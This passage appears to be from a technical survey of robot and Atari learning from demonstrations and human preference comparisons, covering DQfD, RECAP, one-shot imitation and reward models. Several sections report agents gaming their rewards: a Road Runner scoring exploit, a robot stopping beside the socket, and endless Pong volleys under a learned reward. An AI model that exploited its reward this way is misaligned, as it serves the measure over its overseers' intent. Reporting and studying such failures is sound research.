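Hester and colleagues picked 42 Atari games at random. One person played each game between 3 and 12 times, stopping after 20 minutes if the game had not ended. This gave between 5,574 and 75,472 steps per game, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play at 15 steps a second. By comparison, AlphaGo, the Go program that also began with human games, learned from 30 million recorded moves.

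The team trained three networks four times each: DQfD, the baseline without demonstrations, and a network that only imitated the player. They tuned the settings informally on six of the games and used the same settings for all 42.

DQfD scored higher than the baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 31 games DQfD also started out better than pure imitation, although both had learned only from the recordings at that point. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the Q-learning losses, which they say help the network generalise.

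The table shows some of the final results. The agents' scores are averages over each method's best stretch of 3 million steps.

| Game | Player, worst to best | Imitation only | No demonstrations | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 576 | 0 | 4,638 |
| Pitfall | 3,662 to 47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
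| Breakout | 17 to 79 | 4 | 275 | 308 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 to 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Video Pinball | 8,409 to 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

Pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game, although in a few, such as Road Runner, it beat the demonstrator's worst attempt. In most games the network could not reproduce all the demonstrator's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. The demonstrator may have used information that was missing from the four screen images the network received. Foster and colleagues' favourable result for cloning assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, which this network probably couldn't.

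Hester and colleagues count 14 games in which DQfD beat the player's best attempt, which is evidence that an agent can surpass its demonstrator through practice. But the demonstrations usually weren't needed. In 11 of the 14 games, including Breakout and Pong, the baseline also beat the player's best without demonstrations. The exceptions were Hero, James Bond and Amidar, though DQfD's published average in Amidar is slightly below the player's best.

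DQfD's early lead also faded in many games. Hester and colleagues say that the baseline never overtook DQfD in mean score, but their final averages for each game show the baseline ahead in 22 games and DQfD ahead in 20. DQfD set records among published deep reinforcement-learning results in 11 games. The baseline scored even higher in four of these (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar), so those four records should be attributed to the improved baseline. In most games, then, the demonstrations made learning faster but did not make the final agent better.

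### Games that random play cannot solve

The large lasting gains came mostly in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before the score changes. Guessing the right one of 18 actions ten times in a row would take about 3.6 trillion attempts on average. The odds are better in real games because several actions often have the same effect, but they still shrink quickly as the series gets longer. The baseline averaged 0.1 points, so it almost never found a reward to learn from.

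DQfD averaged 4,638 points, eight times as many as pure imitation. The best earlier agent had scored 3,705 without demonstrations, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Demonstrations can therefore replace such an exploration method, but DQfD still scored only about a seventh as much as the player. During training, DQfD drew on the demonstrations increasingly often in this game, probably because they became useful again each time the agent reached a new screen.

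*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) compared a later agent with and without demonstrations on a task that requires pushing a block onto a sensor to get to a large apple. After 5 billion steps, neither version solved the task reliably, but the one with demonstrations performed many more of the relevant actions, even in episodes where it earned no reward.

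Pitfall has very few positive rewards and many negative ones, and no earlier agent had scored above zero. Hester and colleagues give three scores for DQfD: 394.0 in their text, 50.8 in their table of records and 57.3 in their full list of games. They describe both 50.8 and 57.3 as the average over four runs for the best stretch of 3 million steps, and don't explain the difference. They describe 394.0 as an average over such a stretch too, but don't mention averaging over runs, so it is probably the best single run.

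The four-run average is a fairer measure of the method than the record, and it is much less impressive. It is below the 183 points that pure imitation averaged on the same game, so the agent did worse after practising on the score than it did by copying alone. Even the record of 394 is only about a tenth of the player's worst score.

### Which parts of the method matter

Hester and colleagues tested the agent on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert with one loss removed at a time. Without the margin loss, its scores started much lower and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about untried actions. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the initial scores nearly as much.

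The paper also compares DQfD with three older ways of using demonstrations, in two games. The first fills the memory with demonstrations at the start and lets new steps overwrite them. The second keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch, but has no imitation loss. The third is close to DQfD but replaces the margin loss with the usual classification loss. All three did worse than DQfD in both games, even with its sampling scheme and ten-step returns added. DQfD and the third method, which both imitate explicitly, did much better than the other two. DQfD set records in both games, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

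The margin loss can also contradict the true Q-values. In most states a single action makes little difference, since the agent can correct it a fifteenth of a second later, yet the loss requires the player's action to be worth 0.8 more than any other. If the player's action was a mistake, the loss keeps favoring it throughout training. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, objected that this can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. DQfD's results in games such as Breakout show that improvement is often possible, but Video Pinball looks like an example of the problem. The baseline scored three times the player's best there, and DQfD, with the recordings, stayed below it.

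### The reward still needed designing

Earlier Atari agents had trained with every reward clipped to at most 1. Clipping keeps rewards on a similar scale across games with very different scores, but it changes what the agent learns to do. In Private Eye, some actions earn 10 points and others 25,000, and clipping gives the agent no reason to prefer the larger reward. Hester and colleagues concluded that this was why their human player beat earlier agents in many of the games where he or she did so.

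"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" replaced reward clipping with a logarithmic scale, on which a positive reward r becomes log(1 + r). A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and one of 25,000 becomes 10.1. Larger rewards now count for more, but five rewards of 10 still add up to more than a single reward of 25,000. The new scale was not enough on its own, since the baseline used it too and averaged only 154 points in Private Eye. The agent also needed the demonstrations to find the large rewards.

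In Road Runner, agents typically reach superhuman scores through a scoring exploit that looks very different from human play. DQfD's demonstrations contained only human play, with a best score of 20,200, and had fewer steps than those for any other game. DQfD outscored the baseline for the first 36 million steps and then matched it at around 50,000 points. Hester and colleagues don't say outright that DQfD found the exploit, but its score was two and a half times the player's best, so it probably did.

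A demonstration could influence the final behaviour more if it also changed the reward. A later section describes the same algorithm using a reward learned from human judgements instead of the game's score.

### Robot arms with simpler rewards

Unlike Atari games, robot tasks don't come with a score, so an engineer has to write one. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) studied insertion tasks, such as pushing a plug into a socket. When early tests rewarded the robot for getting closer to the bottom of the socket, it settled on a spot on the outside, close to the goal but separated from it by a wall, and never explored the opening. A better shaped reward led the plug first to the opening and then inwards, but balancing the two phases took delicate tuning.

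The alternative is a sparse reward of 10 when the plug is in place and 0 otherwise, which a robot moving at random will rarely earn. Vecerik and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations per task by guiding a robot arm by hand. Each demonstration lasted about five seconds, and recording all 100 took 10 to 15 minutes.

A robot arm's joints can move at any speed, so there is no fixed list of actions to compare. The team therefore used two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. As in DQfD, the demonstrations stayed in the replay memory permanently and received a sampling bonus, but there was no margin loss or other imitation loss.

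On four simulated tasks, the robot learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. With demonstrations, it always did better than a robot trained without them, even one given the shaped reward. It usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the person had needed. A single demonstration was enough for one task, inserting a flexible clip. A real robot arm also learned to insert a real clip, though that result comes from only two runs.

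Nair and colleagues trained a simulated arm on a longer task, stacking blocks into a tower. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and added a cloning loss that applies only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the actor's, a condition they call the Q-filter. If the critic gives the demonstrator's action 3.0 and the actor's 3.4, the actor isn't trained to copy the demonstrator. The demonstrations therefore have less influence as the arm improves, provided the critic is accurate.

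With a reward only for the complete stack, the robot stacked three blocks 99 percent of the time. Pure cloning succeeded 1 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never did. Starting from a cloned policy and then practising also reached only 1 percent, because the actor had learned from the recordings but the critic had not, and updates based on the untrained critic ruined the cloned policy almost at once. Orsini and colleagues later saw the same failure with GAIL's untrained classifier.

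For taller towers, Nair and colleagues rewarded the robot for each block in place. Without the cloning loss, the robot placed one more block and stopped, because going on risked knocking down blocks that already earned reward. Starting some practice episodes from the middle of a demonstration, where the tower was already partly built, reduced this problem and raised success with six blocks from 4 to 32 percent. However, they ran each six-block version only once, and most real robots can't start with a half-built tower on demand.

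### Practising after cloning

General-purpose robots now usually start from large-scale behavioural cloning. A vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, may learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It often handles a task reasonably well but slowly, with pauses and retries, and several groups have gone back to reinforcement learning to improve it.

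*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct the robot. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for ending in failure. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.

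If it predicts 300 remaining steps at one moment and 220 after the robot has used 50 more, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction, so its action had a positive advantage. RECAP labels each action in the training data "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy to predict the action from the situation and the label. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, so it can learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. Corrections by people are always labeled positive because they are assumed to be good, although Amin and colleagues admit that even expert operators are inconsistent.

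Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model that had learned the tasks only from demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50 percent. At assembling boxes, successes per hour dropped after the first round, then doubled after the second.

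*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small actor and critic on top of it. The actor maximises the critic's estimate minus a penalty for departing from the movement that the large model proposes. This penalty is close to the cloning loss of 2017, but has the advantage that the large model can propose a movement in any state, while recorded actions exist only for recorded states. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change tested.

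They used the method on the few seconds of each task that need the most precision, with 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot practice. The success rate for driving a small screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. When plugging in an Ethernet cable, the robot was faster than the fastest expert demonstration in half of its attempts. If the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which the operators had not done in any demonstration. DAgger, trained on the operators' corrections, succeeded about as often but gained much less speed because it still copied people.

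The practice may not have to be repeated for every task. In 2026 Physical Intelligence reported that a single newer model, π0.7, matched the RECAP models, which had been trained separately through practice, on laundry, espresso and boxes. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7's training data included slow and failed attempts, labelled as such. The results are the company's own measurements, and Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) notes that they are hard for outsiders to check because there are no accepted benchmarks.

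All these robots still depend on somebody's definition of success. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a physical robot receives no reward automatically, so a person, a hand-written check or a learned model has to judge each attempt. In one of Amin and colleagues' tests, somebody had decided that a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this rule 97 percent of the time.

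## One demonstration of a new task: one-shot imitation with block stacking

Most of the methods described so far train a separate policy for each task, so a robot that has learned to build one tower of blocks needs new demonstrations and new training to build a different one. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) asked whether a robot could perform a task it had never trained on after a single demonstration, beginning from a different starting position.

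To build a new tower after one demonstration, a robot needs skills such as gripping a block and setting it on another without knocking anything over. It also needs to know the person's intent, in this case which blocks go on which. The skills are the same for every tower, so the robot can learn them in advance from many other towers and use the new demonstration only to work out the intent.

### Training on pairs of demonstrations

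Duan and colleagues named each task by its finished layout. In "ab cd ef gh", a simulated robot arm builds four towers of two blocks each, with A on B, C on D, E on F and G on H. Placing one block on another counts as a stage, so this task has four stages. The blocks start in different places each time. The arm receives their positions relative to its gripper, and whether the gripper is open.

Training repeats these steps:

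1. Pick a training task, such as "ab cd ef gh".
2. Take one recorded demonstration of it, d, and give the whole recording to the network.
3. Take a single moment from another demonstration of the same task, in which the blocks started elsewhere, and give the network the situation o at that moment.
4. Adjust the network so that the action it predicts from o and d is closer to what the demonstrator did at that moment.

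This is behavioural cloning with a whole demonstration, d, as an extra input. To predict well on all the tasks, the network has to extract from d which block goes where. It cannot just repeat the movements in d, because the blocks are in different places in the other recording, and it cannot always build the same towers, because the next pair may show a different layout. Researchers call this meta-learning, since the network learns how to use a demonstration and not just how to do one task. After training, its weights stay fixed, and a person can specify a new layout by supplying one recording of it.

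### From the recording to the next move

The network has three parts that train together. The demonstration network condenses the recording, which can run to thousands of time steps. It drops 95 percent of these steps at random, then encodes how each block relates to the others at each remaining step, for example which block is closest.

It does this with attention, which scores every item in a list, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the items. An item with score uᵢ gets the weight exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). If three blocks have scores of 3, 0 and 0, the first gets 91 percent of the weight, so the result is mostly information about that block. Training determines how the network calculates the scores, and the operation works for any number of blocks.

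The context network compares the condensed recording with the present scene. Suppose A is already on B, and the demonstrator stacked C on D next. Attention over the recording should then give more weight to the moments when C was moving to D, and attention over the present scene should select C and D and output their current positions. The network's output has a fixed size, regardless of the recording's length or the number of blocks, so it can't hold the whole demonstration. This pushes the network to keep only what the next move requires.

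The manipulation network is a small, ordinary network that turns this output into an arm movement. In principle, it could learn to do this without any demonstration of a whole task.

Duan and colleagues did not force the parts to divide the work this way, but the trained network behaved much as they had intended. On a task with six stages, attention over the recording peaked in about six places. Attention over the blocks was mostly on one block at a time, the one the gripper should move towards. The demonstration network uses only the positions of the blocks and the state of the gripper, not the demonstrator's recorded actions, so the skill of moving the arm comes almost entirely from the earlier training.

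### Success on new layouts

Duan and colleagues trained on 140 block layouts and tested on 43 others, with two to ten blocks in each. A hand-written program supplied 1,000 demonstrations for each training layout. The team then ran 100 trials of each layout, with a new demonstration and new starting positions every time.

They also trained networks that received only part of the recording. One received only the final state, which is enough to identify the layout. Another received "snapshots", the last frame of each stage. The table shows success rates on the test tasks, in percent.

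| Stages | Program that gave the demonstrations | Whole recording, DAgger | Whole recording, cloning | Snapshots | Final state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| 6 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 35.9 |
| 7 | 46.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 29.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 |

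Giving the network the whole recording instead of only the final state made little difference on short tasks but raised success by 11 to 15 points at five and six stages. Duan and colleagues suggest that the final state alone gives the network no guidance on which block to stack first. The advantage shrank at seven stages, and at eight the DAgger version with the whole recording did slightly worse than the one with only the final state. The eight-stage figures are all whole percentages, so they probably come from 100 attempts at a single task, which is too few to distinguish 18 percent from 24.

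Giving the network a full recording can even lower its success rate. In a simpler experiment, a point had to move to one of up to ten landmarks, and the demonstration showed which one. With ten landmarks, a network that used attention and received only the final state always succeeded. Networks that received the whole recording succeeded 85.9 percent of the time with attention and 50.5 percent without it. The route to a landmark contains nothing useful beyond its end point, so it only gives the network irrelevant detail to fit.

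Most stacking failures came from poor handling of the blocks. On the eight-stage task, 62 percent of the DAgger version's attempts ended in an irrecoverable accident, such as a block falling off the table, and only 2.4 percent ended in a wrong layout. Some of the attempts that ended in accidents might otherwise have produced a wrong layout, but the network still seems to have identified the right layout nearly every time. Its handling errors are unsurprising, since the program it copied succeeded only 29 percent of the time on this task.

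Cloning did about as well as DAgger, which suggests that one-shot imitation doesn't need an expert to answer queries during training. However, all the training demonstrations had noise injected into their actions, because Duan and colleagues had found in early tests that cloning needed it. The result therefore supports noise injection as much as it supports cloning.

### Is one demonstration enough to identify the task?

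Duan and colleagues claimed that with demonstrations "we can unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task", but their own example casts doubt on this. Suppose a person demonstrates "ab cd ef gh", and the robot then gets the same eight blocks in new places, with A right next to D. If the person wanted those pairs, the robot should carry A across the table to B. If the person wanted any four towers of two, it could simply put A on D. Both readings fit the demonstration, and both are reasonable tasks. The paper's abstract mentions putting all the blocks into two-block towers as an example of a task.

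Duan and colleagues' network would probably carry A to B, because the paired recordings in its training always had the same blocks in the same towers. If the researchers had paired recordings only by tower height, the network could have learned to ignore which block was which. The choice of training pairs therefore resolved the ambiguity, and a user who meant something else could not express it with one recording. A reward inferred from a driver's single route has the same problem.

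In the paper's conclusion, Duan and colleagues said they wanted to extend the method to several demonstrations, for cases where a single demonstration leaves the objective unclear. *ICLR* (2026), which adds visual reasoning to one-shot methods, notes that the same actions in a cluttered scene may fit different objectives. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) adds contact forces to the demonstration, because similar methods rely on images and motion. A video of someone wiping a table, for instance, shows where the cloth went but not how hard the person pressed.

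"One-shot" also describes only the last step. Before the robot could learn a new tower from one demonstration, it needed 140,000 demonstrations of other towers. A program generated these easily, but a person recording one a minute would need more than 2,300 hours. The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones, since all involved stacking the same kind of cube. The method is useful if people will want many more tasks similar to those the robot has already practised. Duan and colleagues thought the most important next step was to train on a much broader range of tasks.

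### Adapting the network with one training step

Another way to use a single demonstration is to train on it briefly. One demonstration is normally far too little to train a large network, so Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, looked for starting weights from which one training step on one demonstration would be enough to learn a new task.

Let L(θ, d) be the error of a network with weights θ at predicting the actions in demonstration d. For each training task, the algorithm takes two demonstrations, d₁ and d₂. It makes one ordinary training step on d₁,

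θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, d₁),

where α sets the size of the step. It then measures the error of the new weights on d₂ and adjusts the original weights θ to reduce L(θ′, d₂), averaged over many tasks. The starting weights don't have to perform any task well themselves. They only have to be easy to adapt, and checking the result on d₂ prevents the network from merely memorising d₁.

Finn and colleagues tested this on a PR2 robot that had to put an object into one of three containers after a demonstration showed which one. For the initial training, an operator using a virtual-reality headset controlled the arm to record about 1,300 demonstrations. The robot then succeeded 90 percent of the time with new objects. A recurrent network that took the demonstration as input, as in Duan and colleagues' approach, was trained on the same data and succeeded only 25 percent of the time, no better than choosing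 a container at random. Earlier work with such networks, however, had used at least 10,000 demonstrations.

The robot could also learn from the video alone, without a record of the arm's movements, but success fell to 68 percent. In a simulated pushing task, using five demonstrations instead of one raised success from 85.8 to 88.8 percent. Finn and colleagues also suggest using several demonstrations to resolve ambiguity. The new tasks again differed little from the old ones. The objects were new, but the robot always had to move to a container and let go, and the researchers had programmed the release by hand.

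### Demonstrations as prompts

Many later systems keep the weights fixed and supply the demonstration as an input, as Duan and colleagues did. Researchers now call this in-context imitation, by analogy with language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The main obstacle has been the need for demonstrations of a huge number of tasks.

Vosylius and Johns (2024) generated the training demonstrations for *Instant Policy* automatically. Their program put everyday objects into a simulator, chose random points on or near them, and moved a gripper from point to point, sometimes with an object attached. Most of these "pseudo-tasks" had no purpose, but they can still teach the network to follow whatever a demonstration shows, as long as each group of recordings used together in training shows the same pseudo-task.

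After training on about 700,000 such trajectories, the network succeeded an average of 71 percent of the time on 24 simulated tasks, given two demonstrations of each. When Vosylius and Johns added 20 demonstrations of each of 12 of these tasks to the training data, success on the other 12 rose from 64 to 82 percent. On a real robot, after some further training on five other tasks, the network succeeded in 89 percent of attempts at 16 everyday tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a kettle on a stove. Three older designs trained on the same data succeeded between 34 and 41 percent of the time.

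Instant Policy's success rate fell sharply when its network received only the final state of each demonstration. Duan and colleagues' network could work from the final state alone because it had already learned how to stack, whereas Instant Policy has to get both the goal and the method from the demonstration.

Vosylius and Johns also demonstrated four tasks on some objects and tested the robot on differently shaped objects of the same kind. The robot succeeded in 40 percent of attempts after one demonstration, 52.5 percent after two, 85 percent after three and 90 percent after four, with each demonstration using a different set of objects. It never unplugged an unfamiliar charger after one or two demonstrations, but succeeded in seven out of ten attempts after four. A single demonstration can't show which of a charger's features matter for the task and which are particular to that charger.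 When the robot was tested on the same objects as in the demonstrations, adding more than two demonstrations made almost no difference.

### A thousand tasks

Learning a new task may not require training a network to imitate. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 everyday tasks in 17 hours, or about a minute each. Their system, MT3, stores the recordings. When a person describes a task in words, MT3 finds the recordings of that kind of action, then chooses the one whose object best matches the shape and position of the object in front of the robot. It moves the gripper to the corresponding place relative to the object and replays the recorded motion.

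MT3 succeeded in 78 percent of attempts at tasks it had recordings of, with the objects in new positions among clutter, and in 68 percent of attempts at 100 tasks with new objects. Unlike in Duan and colleagues' network, the demonstration supplies the skill, as a motion to replay, and the written description supplies most of the intent.

Because MT3 replays a recorded motion, it can't correct an error once the motion has begun. It therefore struggled to put plugs into sockets, which takes millimetre precision, and to fold fabric, which moves unpredictably. It sometimes approached a kettle from the wrong side because it overlooked the spout. It also can't combine two recordings when the right motion lies between them. In a smaller comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task still beat ordinary cloning with 50. But cloning improved faster with more data, and Dreczkowski and colleagues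 expect it to overtake MT3 eventually.

### Many tasks, or many demonstrations of each?

Duan and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations per task, but recent evidence suggests that covering more tasks would have been a better use of the effort. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy line drawings from one demonstration, with the drawing board at a different angle. For the same total number of demonstrations, the networks did better when trained on more drawings with fewer recordings of each. They could copy unfamiliar drawings only after training on a wide variety, and their errors kept falling until there were about 1,000 different drawings.

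With 2,000 training drawings and five demonstrations of each, the network's error on new drawings was 81 percent lower than that of a network that received only a picture of the finished drawing. As in Duan and colleagues' network, attention followed the matching part of the demonstration. When the researchers erased part of the drawing midway, attention jumped back to the corresponding earlier moment and the robot redrew the missing lines. But here, removing the recorded actions from the demonstration made the copies worse.

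The same method did badly when Patel and colleagues trained it on only three ways of folding a sweater. A network given a written instruction succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of attempts at each fold. The network given a demonstration folded the right sleeve correctly every time, but succeeded in only 76 percent of attempts at the left sleeve and 60 percent at the bottom fold. When it failed, it often performed the wrong fold competently. With only three tasks, it evidently had not learned to ignore irrelevant details of the demonstration, such as how long it took and where the sweater lay. Duan and colleagues had argued in 2017 that language systems were not yet good enough to describe complex tasks to robots, but written instructions are now clearly better for choosing between three known folds.

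Companies have begun to report one-shot imitation at a much larger scale. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that performs new tasks after one example, though the company calls the tasks "simple and short-horizon". The example lasts 3 to 12 seconds, according to tbreak. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59 percent on ten tasks.

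Skild AI's *Introducing S1* claims that one video is enough to teach tasks of up to ten minutes. According to DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1*, the company's own comparison found that a model prompted with a video scored 66 percent on new tasks, while one prompted with words scored 9 percent. Both had trained on 100,000 hours of data. Skild also estimated that one video was as useful as further training on about 380 demonstrations, but The Rundown AI notes that further training on 2,000 demonstrations raised the score to 86 percent.

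The companies made these measurements themselves. A demonstration also doesn't help every large model. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a language model controlled a robot directly and one demonstration brought no overall improvement. It is also unclear whether one demonstration could teach a robot a movement it had never made, because Patel and colleagues' unfamiliar tabletop tasks recombined movements that the robot had already practised.

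## A backflip taught by comparisons: learning from human preferences

Learning from demonstrations requires a person or program that can already do the task, which rules out many things people would like robots to do. For example, nobody has a body like a simulated one-legged robot's, and steering its joints through a backflip by remote control would be extremely hard. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and tell which looks more like a backflip.

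Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a training method on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted people with no technical background to be able to teach tasks that they could recognise but not necessarily perform. The paper, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, came out in June 2017, two months after DQfD, and its method became the main alternative to demonstrations.

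Christiano and colleagues also had to limit the raters' work, because deep reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than a person can give. Their Atari agents practised for 50 million steps, which is over 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts reward, on the raters' judgements and used it to score all the practice. In the Atari experiments, the raters compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which amounted to about half a percent of the practice.

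### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of clips from this practice, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

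A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person can't compare. The agent acts at random at first, so the earliest comparisons are between clips of random movement. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. Comparisons then became less frequent as training went on.

The reward model consisted of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward was the average of their normalised predictions. To choose its questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. This worked worse than choosing pairs at random in some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from the method and returned to choosing pairs at random.

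Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On robot tasks, a model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained to predict each clip's true total reward, which a program supplied, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

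### From choices to rewards

The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of the two clips, each summed over all the steps in the clip. The model assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings are similar in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Ziebart and colleagues used the same formula for taxi routes, but here it is applied to a choice between only two options.

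If the predicted sums are 3 and 2, then P = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73 percent. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, since only the difference matters. The comparisons can't determine whether rewards are positive or negative overall, so the program shifts them to an average of zero. In tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls, this shift could change what the agent learns, as GAIL's always-positive reward did. Christiano and colleagues removed all early endings, mainly because an ending gives the agent information about the task that didn't come from the raters.

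People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The paper therefore assumes that 10 percent of answers are random, which changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05.

| Difference in predicted reward | Chance of preferring the better clip | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% |

Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Without the allowance for careless answers, if the model predicts a difference of 1 in the first clip's favor and the person picks that clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model is almost three times as strong. If the predicted difference is 10 and the person picks the wrong clip by mistake, the model undergoes a large correction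 without the allowance. With the allowance it hardly changes, because the formula already gives careless answers some probability.

Each answer applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which moment decided the answer. The model has to infer this from many clips that share some situations and differ in others.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

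On eight simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. The team also tried using a program as the rater, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. After 1,400 of its answers, agents did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes it easier to learn from. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the four-legged "ant", where they were more useful. The contractors were told to prefer an ant that was standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

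Each result with human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks. The instructions also came close to stating the reward. For the one-legged robot, raters were to look first at how far a particular joint moved to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. These tests show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words, but they are weaker evidence about goals that are hard to state.

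The Atari results, from seven games and 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. A set of human comparisons often trained an agent only about as well as a set 40 percent smaller from the simulated rater. In Breakout, even the simulated rater's comparisons led to scores of only 20 to 50. In the racing game Enduro, however, agents trained on human comparisons beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's score. An agent acting at random hardly ever passes another car, but the raters preferred any clip in which it came closer to doing so. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) called the eventual Enduro results superhuman.

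Human labels failed on Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on them never learned to beat the first level, while the one trained on the simulated rater's answers eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game confused the human raters. Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human answers for the same game missed fine distinctions within a clip, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, although its predictions still agreed well with the score over longer stretches of play.

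### Behaviours without a reward function

The backflip was a better test of the method's purpose, because the simulator had no reward for it. Hopper, a robot consisting of a single jointed leg, learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, it practised for about 70 hours in simulation, according to Amodei and colleagues.

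They also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand. Its main term multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increased with the robot's height, among other things. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but they found the result much less elegant. They published videos of both flips but no measurements, so the claim rests on how the flips look, which is a reasonable way to judge a backflip.

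The same method used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of each episode, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers judged the clips for all three behaviours themselves, so the experiments don't show that an untrained person could have taught these behaviours.

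### Endless volleys

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning on several tasks, and it worked badly, though it would have been more convenient because the raters could finish before the long training run. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept the ball going in extremely long volleys that repeated the same movements.

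Early comparisons come from an agent that can barely play, so they presumably show many missed balls and few points won. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can then predict too much reward, and training encourages the agent to pursue it. The simulated rater gave the answers in this test, so human error can't be the cause.

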